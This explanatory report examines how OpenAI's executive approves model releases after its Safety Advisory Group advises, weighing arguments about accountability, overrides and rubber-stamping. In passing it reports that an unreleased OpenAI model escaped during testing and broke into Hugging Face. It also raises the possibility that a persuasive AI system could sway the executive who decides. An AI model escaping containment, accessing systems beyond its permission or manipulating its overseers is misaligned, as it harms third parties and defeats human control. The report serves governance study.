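# Executive sign-off on AI safety committee release recommendations: how much oversight it provides

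## How a release recommendation reaches the executive

Executive sign-off is a senior executive's formal approval to release a new AI model after an internal safety committee has made its recommendation. The committee recommends whether the company should release the model, and with what safeguards. Its recommendation binds the executive only if the company's rules make it binding. At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides. Such approval may be a real check on a release, or it may be rubber-stamping, which here means approving without the information, time, authority or willingness to decide otherwise. Much depends on the steps that come before sign-off.

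Developers set out those steps in a frontier safety framework, a published set of rules for testing their most capable ("frontier") models and deciding on their release. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrates the common pattern. The developer sorts risks into tiers according to what a model can do and attaches safeguards to each tier. It then tests the model, allows a margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. METR drew the sample mainly from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and a Californian statute, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so the pattern is now partly a matter of regulation. METR says it does not believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

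Safeguards seldom remove a risk entirely, and someone has to accept what remains, called the residual risk, before release. At OpenAI, the executive who approves the release also accepts the residual risk. The test results, safeguard reports, dissents and summaries used to make the decision are called the safety record.

OpenAI notes that the two main reports in its framework parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival developer, and that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed some of the framework's criteria. The procedure described from here on is OpenAI's and does not bind other companies.

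### Which releases need a recommendation

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, is the latest known. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI deals with lesser harms by other means.

Within that limit, OpenAI tracks three capability areas: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself). An area qualifies if there is a plausible causal path from it to severe harm and OpenAI can measure it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with tools from about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. This version no longer includes persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through usage policies and misuse investigations,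 so a model's persuasive ability does not trigger the procedure.

Each tracked area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for example by giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model creates a way to cause severe harm that has no ready precedent, such as by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

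The procedure applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company. It also applies to agentic systems (those that carry out tasks by taking their own actions) if they substantially advance the frontier, including significant agents that only employees use. An existing model can come back under review when OpenAI changes the conditions of its use in ways that make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. This might happen if OpenAI lets customers retrain the model or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or if an update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. If it is unclear whether a model falls under the framework, the SAG has the final say, which is one of the few decisions the committee makes outright.

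### The Capabilities Report

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model that it suspects knows a good deal of biology. The first formal step is a set of automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. Each test measures a proxy for dangerous capability and has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The tests for biological weapons cover the stages of making one, from ideation and acquisition to formulation and release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work.

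The tests are meant to show what a determined adversary could get out of the model, so OpenAI runs them at the most capable settings, with the best available supporting software, on a version that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds. It treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

The results go into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect their interpretation, and the report goes to the SAG. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI does not name a team to compile the report. Under the December 2023 plan, quoted in the essay *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a dedicated Preparedness team was to run the evaluations and compile the reports. OpenAI dissolved that team in late July 2026 and divided its biological and cyber work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по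 экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian news item relaying Financial Times reporting. The company kept the framework.

The SAG then decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI describes this as a holistic judgment based on all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold is not enough by itself. If the SAG concludes that the model has crossed the capability threshold, it recommends safeguards and an assessment of them. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it may conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and recommend no further action.

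If there is too little evidence for either conclusion, the SAG can recommend a "deep dive". This might mean laboratory studies, an assessment by an outside evaluator, or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model do harm. The SAG may also seek independent expert opinion on the evidence, but OpenAI does not require it to.

### The Safeguards Report

If the hypothetical model reaches High capability in biology, OpenAI also compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the planned release could cause severe harm and matches each to the safeguards and security controls meant to prevent it. The report should also describe how well those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and note any significant limitations of the information. Many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, so OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new ones and little new stress-testing.

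For human misuse, the report can rest on several kinds of claim. OpenAI may argue that malicious users cannot extract the dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a refusal). It may argue instead that monitoring would catch such users before they did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Each claim needs its own evidence. The framework's examples include red-teamers' success rate with given resources, the results of public jailbreak bounties, and how long OpenAI takes to patch a known jailbreak. OpenAI warns against reading these examples as a definitive checklist.

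The other danger is a misaligned model that causes the harm on its own. OpenAI also calls for a safeguards report on this danger when a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked area. In it, OpenAI might show that the model cannot carry out long tasks without a person directing it, or that it reliably follows instructions and applies human values even in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI might instead rely on human and automated oversight to detect and stop harmful actions, or on restricted permissions that leave the model unable to take them.

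Once it has both reports, the SAG assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI does not quantify that standard. The SAG weighs the model's capability level, the threat model (OpenAI's account of how harm would occur, which the SAG has approved), and the evidence on the safeguards. It also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds.

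That baseline can affect the outcome. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own requirements. Its conditions for doing so require it to rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

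### What the SAG can find, and what the executive does with it

If the SAG is confident in the safeguards, it can recommend deployment. It can also ask for further evaluation of their effectiveness. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend different release conditions, or additional or stronger safeguards, that would reduce the risk enough. In the biology example, the committee might recommend that OpenAI give only vetted researchers access to the model's full abilities. OpenAI says the SAG will strive to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating the risk. The listed outcomes do not include a flat recommendation never to release the model, although a finding of insufficient safeguards amounts to advice against releasing it as planned.

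Every recommendation then goes to OpenAI Leadership, which Appendix B of the framework defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". This person makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy, and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI describes these decisions as "informed by" the SAG's recommendations. The same person is responsible for resourcing the framework, so a recommendation for more work on safeguards goes to the person who would have to provide the resources for it.

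The executive receives the SAG's recommendation on next steps, with any applicable risks and the committee's rationale. The Capabilities Report goes to the SAG, which reviews both reports. The framework doesn't provide for routinely sending the two reports to the executive, though the executive may ask for them. Security is a partial exception, since OpenAI promises that its leadership will receive reports on the regular assessments of its security controls.

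The executive may approve or reject the SAG's recommendation. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, whether the executive releases a model that the SAG wanted to hold back or holds back one that the SAG would have released. The framework has no separate procedure for either case.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach the SAG and the committee's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI also commits to publishing its findings, including its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise them. Employees who suspect a breach of the framework can raise it under a separate company policy.

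The board sits above the executive. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports and information from leadership. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision, order a revised course of action, or do both. Appendix B assigns review to the SSC and reversal to the board as a whole. A release can ordinarily go ahead on the executive's decision without the board's consent, though the board may choose to intervene.

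### The SAG's place in Appendix B

OpenAI describes the SAG as an internal, cross-functional group of company leaders. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published the same day as the framework, describes the members as "internal safety leaders". The framework does not state how many seats the group has or name its members.

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designate, appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them for continuity. The chair makes any final decisions the SAG needs to make, and OpenAI expects the post to rotate. The person who receives the committee's advice therefore also chooses the people who give it, and can replace them within a year by letting their terms run out.

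The framework states, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership can make decisions without the SAG's participation and that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This means the SAG cannot hold up a release by withholding its recommendation or asking for another round of tests. Appendix B makes the SAG responsible for reviewing each deployment within the framework's scope, but leadership can decide before that review is complete.

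In an emergency, such as a sudden change in OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety, the company can ask the SAG to fast-track a report. The SAG chair should then coordinate with leadership on any immediate reaction. Changes to the framework follow the ordinary route. The SAG reviews the proposed change and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, so the SAG cannot veto changes to the rules that define its own role.

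OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 to help both its leadership and its board be "best prepared for the safety decisions they need to make". *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage from that time that made leadership the decision-maker, as version 2 does, and had the SAG send all reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Version 2 has no clause requiring reports to go to both. The SAG's recommendations go to leadership, while the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has visibility into processes and may require reports from leadership.

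### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap. The newer one refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for detail on how deployments are governed, and the chief executive or a designate still makes the release decision.

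The new document adds to what OpenAI has to assess and write down. Its legal definitions set a much lower bar for harm, covering foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. It brings in harmful manipulation and loss of control alongside cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI concedes that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and it expects to address most of that risk through monitoring after release rather than tests beforehand.

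To assess residual risk, OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of the harm against the safeguards and applies safety margins. It reports that it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule out that they had. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures to reduce it.

If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents a justification, which must include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might cease to hold. The justification draws on recommendations from the SAG and, "as available and appropriate", from external experts. The Preparedness Framework provides for a record of the SAG's reasoning and, for major deployments, a public account of the decision, but it does not require a statement in advance of what would make an accepted risk unacceptable.

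The reasoning can also become outdated. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report it prepares under the European rules for its most capable models, with exceptions, such as when it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. It also undertakes to update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a serious incident, further training that changes what the model can do, or something else has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk.

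The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the provider of the company's models in the European Union, also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The document gives it no express power to reverse a release. Material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework go before both that board and the SSC, which by then sits under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI publishes the changes with its reasons within 30 days. The SAG, the general counsel, the chief information security officer, executive leadership and several others may propose such updates, and OpenAI's legal function runs the process.

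### The wording of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes the SAG's part more recently. OpenAI divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and deployment outside the company, and it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also mentions "safety cases", a term from fields such as aviation and nuclear power for a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group" and overseen by the SSC.

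In April 2025, reviewing each in-scope deployment was a stated responsibility of the SAG. The "may" in the November post is weaker and can be read two ways. It could reflect the post's wider subject, since the post covers determinations at every stage, including many in research and internal use that version 2 never required OpenAI to put before the SAG. It could also mean that SAG review is now optional for public releases. OpenAI also does not say that the safety review between stages is the same as the SAG's review.

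According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article on the same post, any OpenAI employee can propose a safety incident for publication, and if people inside the company disagree about publishing it, the SAG makes the final decision.

The table sets out who holds which role at OpenAI, by type of decision. A dash means that the rules described above name nobody.

| Decision | Who recommends or proposes | Who decides | Who learns of it | Who can reverse it |
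|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a covered model (April 2025) | SAG | CEO or a designate | SSC, through its visibility into processes; employees, in summary, on request; the public, for major deployments | Board |
| Whether the framework covers an unclear case (April 2025) | – | SAG | – | – |
| Change to the Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | SAG | CEO or a designate | – | Board |
| Material update to the Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | SAG, executive leadership, general counsel and others | – (the legal function oversees the process) | SSC; board of OpenAI Ireland; the public, within 30 days | – |
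| Disputed publication of a safety incident (November 2026) | Any employee | SAG | – | – |

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Most of this account rests on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company has said it will replace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the company, more mildly, as "looking to evolve" the framework.

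No rewritten version of the framework was publicly known by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks after the announcement, still applied the existing framework and linked to the framework's April 2025 announcement. It also designated Astra the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, although OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

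At the end of September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as saying that it was working on a framework "to codify these practices". The guidelines explicitly exclude internal and external deployment, so the framework may be the promised rewrite or a separate document on training.

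## The case for executive approval and the case against it

Under OpenAI's current rules, the chief executive or a designate decides on a release after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and may disagree with it. Defenders and critics mostly agree about what the rules are but disagree about whether such approval can be a meaningful check, which depends on what "meaningful" requires.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a board. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes its reasons for releasing a model is being transparent, but it is accountable only if some forum can question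 it and act on the answers.

By this standard the SAG is not a forum to which the executive answers, because its members advise the person who appointed them. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes closer because it can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. It is less clear whether an executive would face consequences. The heaviest consequence the board can impose is dismissal. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* recounts that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and that he was back after about five days.

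Some people at OpenAI accept part of Bovens's standard. Kai Chen, the company's head of alignment research, said in September 2026 that development decisions "need evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes terms that include access to unreleased models, source code and staff discussions, and public reports afterwards. Those terms do not include a say over releases, so the evaluators can question OpenAI but cannot impose anything on it.

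This standard is limited because accountability in Bovens's sense mostly operates after the event. An executive who approved a release that caused a catastrophe can answer for it fully without helping anyone. For harms on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers, accountability matters mainly if the prospect of having to answer for a decision changes how the executive acts beforehand.

### The case for one person deciding

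OpenAI's framework gives little of the reasoning behind its rule on executive approval, so much of the case for the rule has to come from the company's other statements and from older arguments about organisations.

One of those arguments concerns what political theorists call the problem of many hands. If ten committee members approve a release that goes badly, each can say that the other nine were persuaded, or that they personally saw only the biology results. Bovens discusses several responses, including a hierarchical one in which the person at the top answers for everyone below. British financial regulators reasoned similarly when they made named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank. At OpenAI, the executive who approves a release also accepts the residual risk, so the company cannot plausibly claim afterwards that nobody made the decision.

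Having a named decision-maker helps only if outsiders, or at least the board, know who that person was. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive designate someone else and does not require the company to publish that person's name. Anyone who defends executive approval on this ground should want the framework to require it.

A second argument for executive approval is that safeguards use computing power and staff time and delay products. Constantin, reporting in August 2026 on the planned rewrite of the framework, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. When OpenAI held back some of its training work that month, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said the work would wait for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. No advisory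 committee could commit the company to that much compute or to such a delay. Someone with a budget has to agree to the stronger safeguards a committee recommends, so it makes some sense for that person to decide whether the model may be released without them.

But an executive who can commit resources can also withhold them. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, cites a Fortune report that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, never received the computing power the company had promised it. A board could also set aside a safety budget in advance. The argument about money shows that the executive must be involved, but not that the executive must make the final decision.

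Defenders also point out that an executive can be stricter than the advisers. The SAG considers only severe harm in three tracked areas, while an executive might also hold a model back because it manipulates users or because the company could not support it properly. In October 2026, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said, "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," in a statement reported by Reuters and carried in Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*.

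If executives are valuable because they may refuse releases that a committee would allow, they need the power to block a release, but not the power to approve one the committee would refuse. A rule requiring both the SAG and the executive to approve a release would keep all the extra caution and stop executives from overriding the SAG to release a model.

The last argument for executive approval is the only one that justifies letting an executive release a model against the committee's advice. A committee with a veto but no responsibility for the product may block releases too readily, because its members would be blamed for a harmful release and get little credit for a useful one. Economists have long made the same complaint about drug regulators, because people notice when a bad drug reaches patients but mostly don't notice when a good one is kept from them.

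Suppose a release brings benefits worth B and has a probability p of causing harm worth H. The release is worth making if B is greater than p × H. But whoever decides feels only a fraction b of the benefit and a fraction h of the harm, and so will release the model whenever p is below (b/h) × (B/H). If B is 10 and H is 1,000, the right cut-off is a 1% chance of harm. A committee that feels the harm ten times as strongly as the benefit will refuse anything above 0.1%, while an executive who feels the benefit ten times as strongly as the harm will accept a risk of up to 10%. Much of the dispute over sign-off is about whether the committee's or the executive's ratio of b to h is further from one, and neither side has a good way of measuring it.

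OpenAI's view of the benefits of release helps explain why it would worry about a committee refusing too often. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, have argued that a safer future is one with broadly distributed power, and that society becomes resilient to AI much as it did to cars, through better roads and seat belts. According to a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the company has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. If so, a committee that blocks a release may be adding to the danger. The car analogy is weakest for the harms that the framework covers, because people could improve roads after each crash, while a single release that kills thousands leaves much less room for learning.

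OpenAI wants government evaluators, like its own, to advise and the company to decide. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US agency, to evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments". *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage and a journalist's remark that the blueprint is unclear about what should happen if tests suggest a model is too dangerous. It also quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who welcomed the proposal because it would keep testing from turning into a licensing regime.

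However, there is little evidence that the SAG would refuse too readily. Its members depend on the executive for reappointment, and OpenAI asks them to be as non-disruptive as possible. Excessive refusal is more of a concern with an independent committee that holds a veto, which OpenAI's management has not set up. The SSC comes closest. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch report on the SSC's conversion into an independent board committee, describes it as able to delay a release until the company meets safety criteria. A defender can therefore fairly say that critics exaggerate when they claim the executive answers to no one.

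### The case against

Critics start from the executive's interest in release. Toner and McCauley (2024) drew on their time as OpenAI directors in an Economist article, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*. They argued that OpenAI was the most favourable case possible for self-governance, because a non-profit controlled the business and the board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity. If self-governance could not withstand the profit motive there, they saw no reason to rely on it elsewhere, and they wanted governments to regulate instead. They wrote, in a passage that TIME (2024) quotes, that even well-meant self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" without external oversight.

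They are also parties to the dispute. Both sat on the board that dismissed Altman, and both left when he returned. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner alleged that Altman had repeatedly given the board false information about the company's formal safety processes. OpenAI's board rejected the two former directors' charges. Quartz reported that its chair, Bret Taylor, replied to the podcast by citing a law firm's review, which found that the dismissal "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding makes it hard to present the November 2023 dismissal as a fight over an unsafe model. It does not affect the structural argument, which rests only on the fact that a board with full legal authority over its chief executive could not make his removal last.

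Critics also object to the executive's power over the advisers. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his post as head of the Preparedness team without announcing it publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor had also left the post by April 2025, when OpenAI said it had brought all safety governance under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years.

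It is less clear what happened to the team after that. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report of the team's disbandment in July 2026 and says the team still exists. Gulf News, however, relays an OpenAI statement that other teams had taken over the team's responsibilities. For this report, the team's exact status matters less than who has the power to reorganise it. People who depend on an executive for their posts may soften their advice without being asked, in which case the executive has no need to override it.

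In October 2026, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said that their treatment would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Even a justified dismissal can discourage dissent if the remaining employees cannot tell why it happened.

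#### Whether the framework guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed criticism of the rules themselves in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use affordance theory, a method from the study of designed objects that looks at what an object makes easy or hard to do, and for whom. Applied to a policy document, the method sorts clauses by how strongly they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, or discourage or refuse it. Only demands and refusals count as impossible to work around.

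A clause-by-clause analysis of OpenAI's April 2025 framework found no demands on the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). By its reading, the framework requests oversight from the SSC and requests that OpenAI evaluate some risks in a few of the 24 categories in a standard catalogue. It also allows the chief executive to reject the SAG's advice or bypass the group entirely. The only clause the analysis classes as a refusal restricts the advisers, by stopping the SAG from blocking a decision by filibuster. The analysis also raises a possibility peculiar to this industry, that a sufficiently persuasive AI system might influence the chief executive, on whose judgment the decision depends.

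Coggins and colleagues go too far when they explain the lack of demands partly by remarking that the framework is materially nothing more than a PDF file. On that reasoning no written policy could demand anything, and it would be hard to explain how the same PDF can refuse something to the SAG. A better explanation is that rules inside a company bind people to the extent that someone above them enforces the rules. The chief executive can hold the SAG to the filibuster clause, but only the board or the law can hold the chief executive to the rest of the framework. California can now fine developers that break their own frameworks, which gives the text some outside force, but the framework permits an executive to reject the SAG's advice, so doing that does not break it.

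The paper also relies on an out-of-date notice from May 2024 when it describes Altman as a co-leader of the SSC. By that September, OpenAI had announced that he was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. This error weakens the paper's claim that the SSC lacks independence, but it does not affect the main finding, which is about what the executive may do.

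#### What departing staff have said

Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI have publicly criticised the company on leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, said when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned that October and wrote that no frontier developer was ready for it. Obsolete collected both statements, along with a less famous one that may be more relevant to sign-off. A former employee wrote that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it, because safety procedures were so compartmentalised.

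David Robinson's departure in October 2026 is especially significant because he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, summarised by Gulf News, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, and he called for layered safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI rejected his account.

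Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, made a similar complaint. He resigned in February 2026 and suggested that the company found it hard to act according to its principles, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, and colleagues who thought the process worked had little reason to publish essays about it. As reported, these statements are mostly about pace and priorities. None of them describes a release that an executive approved against a committee's recommendation. They are evidence of the pressure on an approver, but they provide little evidence of how any approver responded to it.

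The same caution applies to the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. He blames the Hugging Face breach on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has tested the allegations. The breach also happened while OpenAI was testing its models, including one it had not released, so it could have happened even if an executive had carefully reviewed every release.

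#### Approval as ritual

A different kind of critic uses the vocabulary of Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he tried to explain why auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. He observed that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems for checking itself and spent less time examining the work itself. This often reassured people because managers could show that a process existed and that someone had inspected it, but it remained unclear whether the work was any better. Power called such exercises rituals of verification. When one failed, the usual response was to add another layer of checking.

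Power's description, though not written about AI, fits the upper levels of OpenAI's procedure quite well. At each step up from the testers to the SAG, the executive and the SSC, the reviewer sees less of the model itself and relies more on paperwork. An honest and diligent executive could approve every release this way without adding anything to the review.

The ritual thesis has its own weakness, because it is difficult to refute when good checking and empty checking produce similar documents. It also gives little reason to doubt the lowest level of the procedure, where people attack the model and record what it does.

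### How the published frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions, one of which was risk governance. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and scored phrases such as "we may consider" lower than firm promises. One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

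| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% |

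The last row is a hypothetical company that has adopted the best provisions found among the twelve. The gap between this company and the median is largest in governance. This suggests that the companies already know how to write stronger governance rules, and that most have not adopted the ones their competitors use.

Stelling and colleagues offer some support to both sides. They count a dedicated executive risk officer as good practice, which supports the idea that one senior person should carry responsibility. But they value the role because it helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety, and an executive whose job is risk is in a different position from a chief executive whose job includes revenue. The median score on that criterion was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and only G42, Cohere and Microsoft also mentioned a comparable role. The researchers also complain that it is often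 unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is unusually clear on that point.

The governance figure covers audit, culture, transparency and the board as well as sign-off, so it is not a score for sign-off alone. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down, not what they did, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework had promised. A careful company that publishes little would score badly. The Anthropic scores predate the company's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework.

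### Not knowing enough, and knowing and overriding

Critics of executive approval make two different complaints, though they tend to present them as one. The first is uninformed assent, a kind of rubber-stamping in which the executive approves the committee's recommendation without knowing enough to judge it. The second is an override towards release, in which the executive understands the committee's objection and goes ahead anyway. An executive can hardly be guilty of both in the same decision. They are nearly opposites, because an executive who overrides the committee has exercised judgment, though perhaps badly.

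Some of the evidence concerns uninformed assent, and some concerns overrides. Power's account of ritual and the former employee's complaint about compartmentalised procedures are both about uninformed assent. So is a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, which the company called unfair, since less testing leaves everyone with less information. Toner and McCauley's argument about profit mainly gives reason to expect overrides. Coggins and colleagues are also mostly concerned with overrides, but the clause that lets an executive decide without the SAG does not fit neatly into either group. If the committee has not yet given its advice, the executive has nothing to override and also knows less than they should.

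Making the SAG's advice binding would stop executives from overriding it, but could make them less careful about approving favourable recommendations. An executive who could not release a model against the committee's wishes would have much less reason to study a recommendation to release, because the committee would already have settled the hard question. If the committee had missed something, fewer people with authority would be looking for it. The executive would also have a stronger motive to appoint members who seldom object, and if the executive did so, the ban on overrides would do little good.

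A milder remedy would require the executive to explain every override to the board in writing. This is probably better than leaving overrides unexplained, but it adds work only when the executive disagrees with the committee, so a busy executive will agree. Personal liability can have the same effect if following an expert committee counts as a defence, because the executive's safest course is then to do whatever the committee recommends and keep a record of the recommendation.

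Giving executives more information would help them judge recommendations independently instead of approving them uninformed, but it could also help them dismiss valid safety concerns. Suppose OpenAI gave its executive the whole safety record, including the dissents and the caveats about each test, and a technical adviser to go through it. The executive could then notice a mistake by the SAG, but could also pick out, from several hundred pages, the caveat that made an unwelcome result look doubtful. An executive who wants to launch a model next week would find that easier with more material and an adviser of their own choosing.

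These arguments rest on incentives, whose effects may be small. They still suggest that a rule should treat agreement and disagreement with the committee alike. The rule could require executives to explain every decision in their own words, including approvals that follow the advice, to a forum that can question them. This would meet more of Bovens's definition than a duty to explain only overrides. Power would no doubt point out that reasons can become boilerplate, and the forum would have to ask about them often enough to prevent that.

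### Facts on which the cases depend

The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and partly about facts that someone could in principle find out. Showing that executives can be stricter than their advisers requires actual cases in which they were, and showing that commercial interest wins requires cases in which an executive released a model over an objection. If both kinds of case exist, it also matters how often each occurs and how large the risks are.

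If executives and committees agree over a long period, the advice may have been good, or the advisers may have learned what the executive would accept. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what executives read before they approve, how long they have, and whether they ever send a recommendation back. It also matters how much of the committee's work an executive can reasonably take on trust, because no chief executive can repeat a laboratory study of pathogens.

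The claim about responsibility depends on whether the person who signed faces consequences when a release goes wrong. If they usually don't, naming one person achieves little more than spreading the decision over ten. The danger of leaving the choice to one executive depends on whether a board, a regulator or anyone else could and would stop a release in time.

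## When executives followed or overrode safety advice at AI companies

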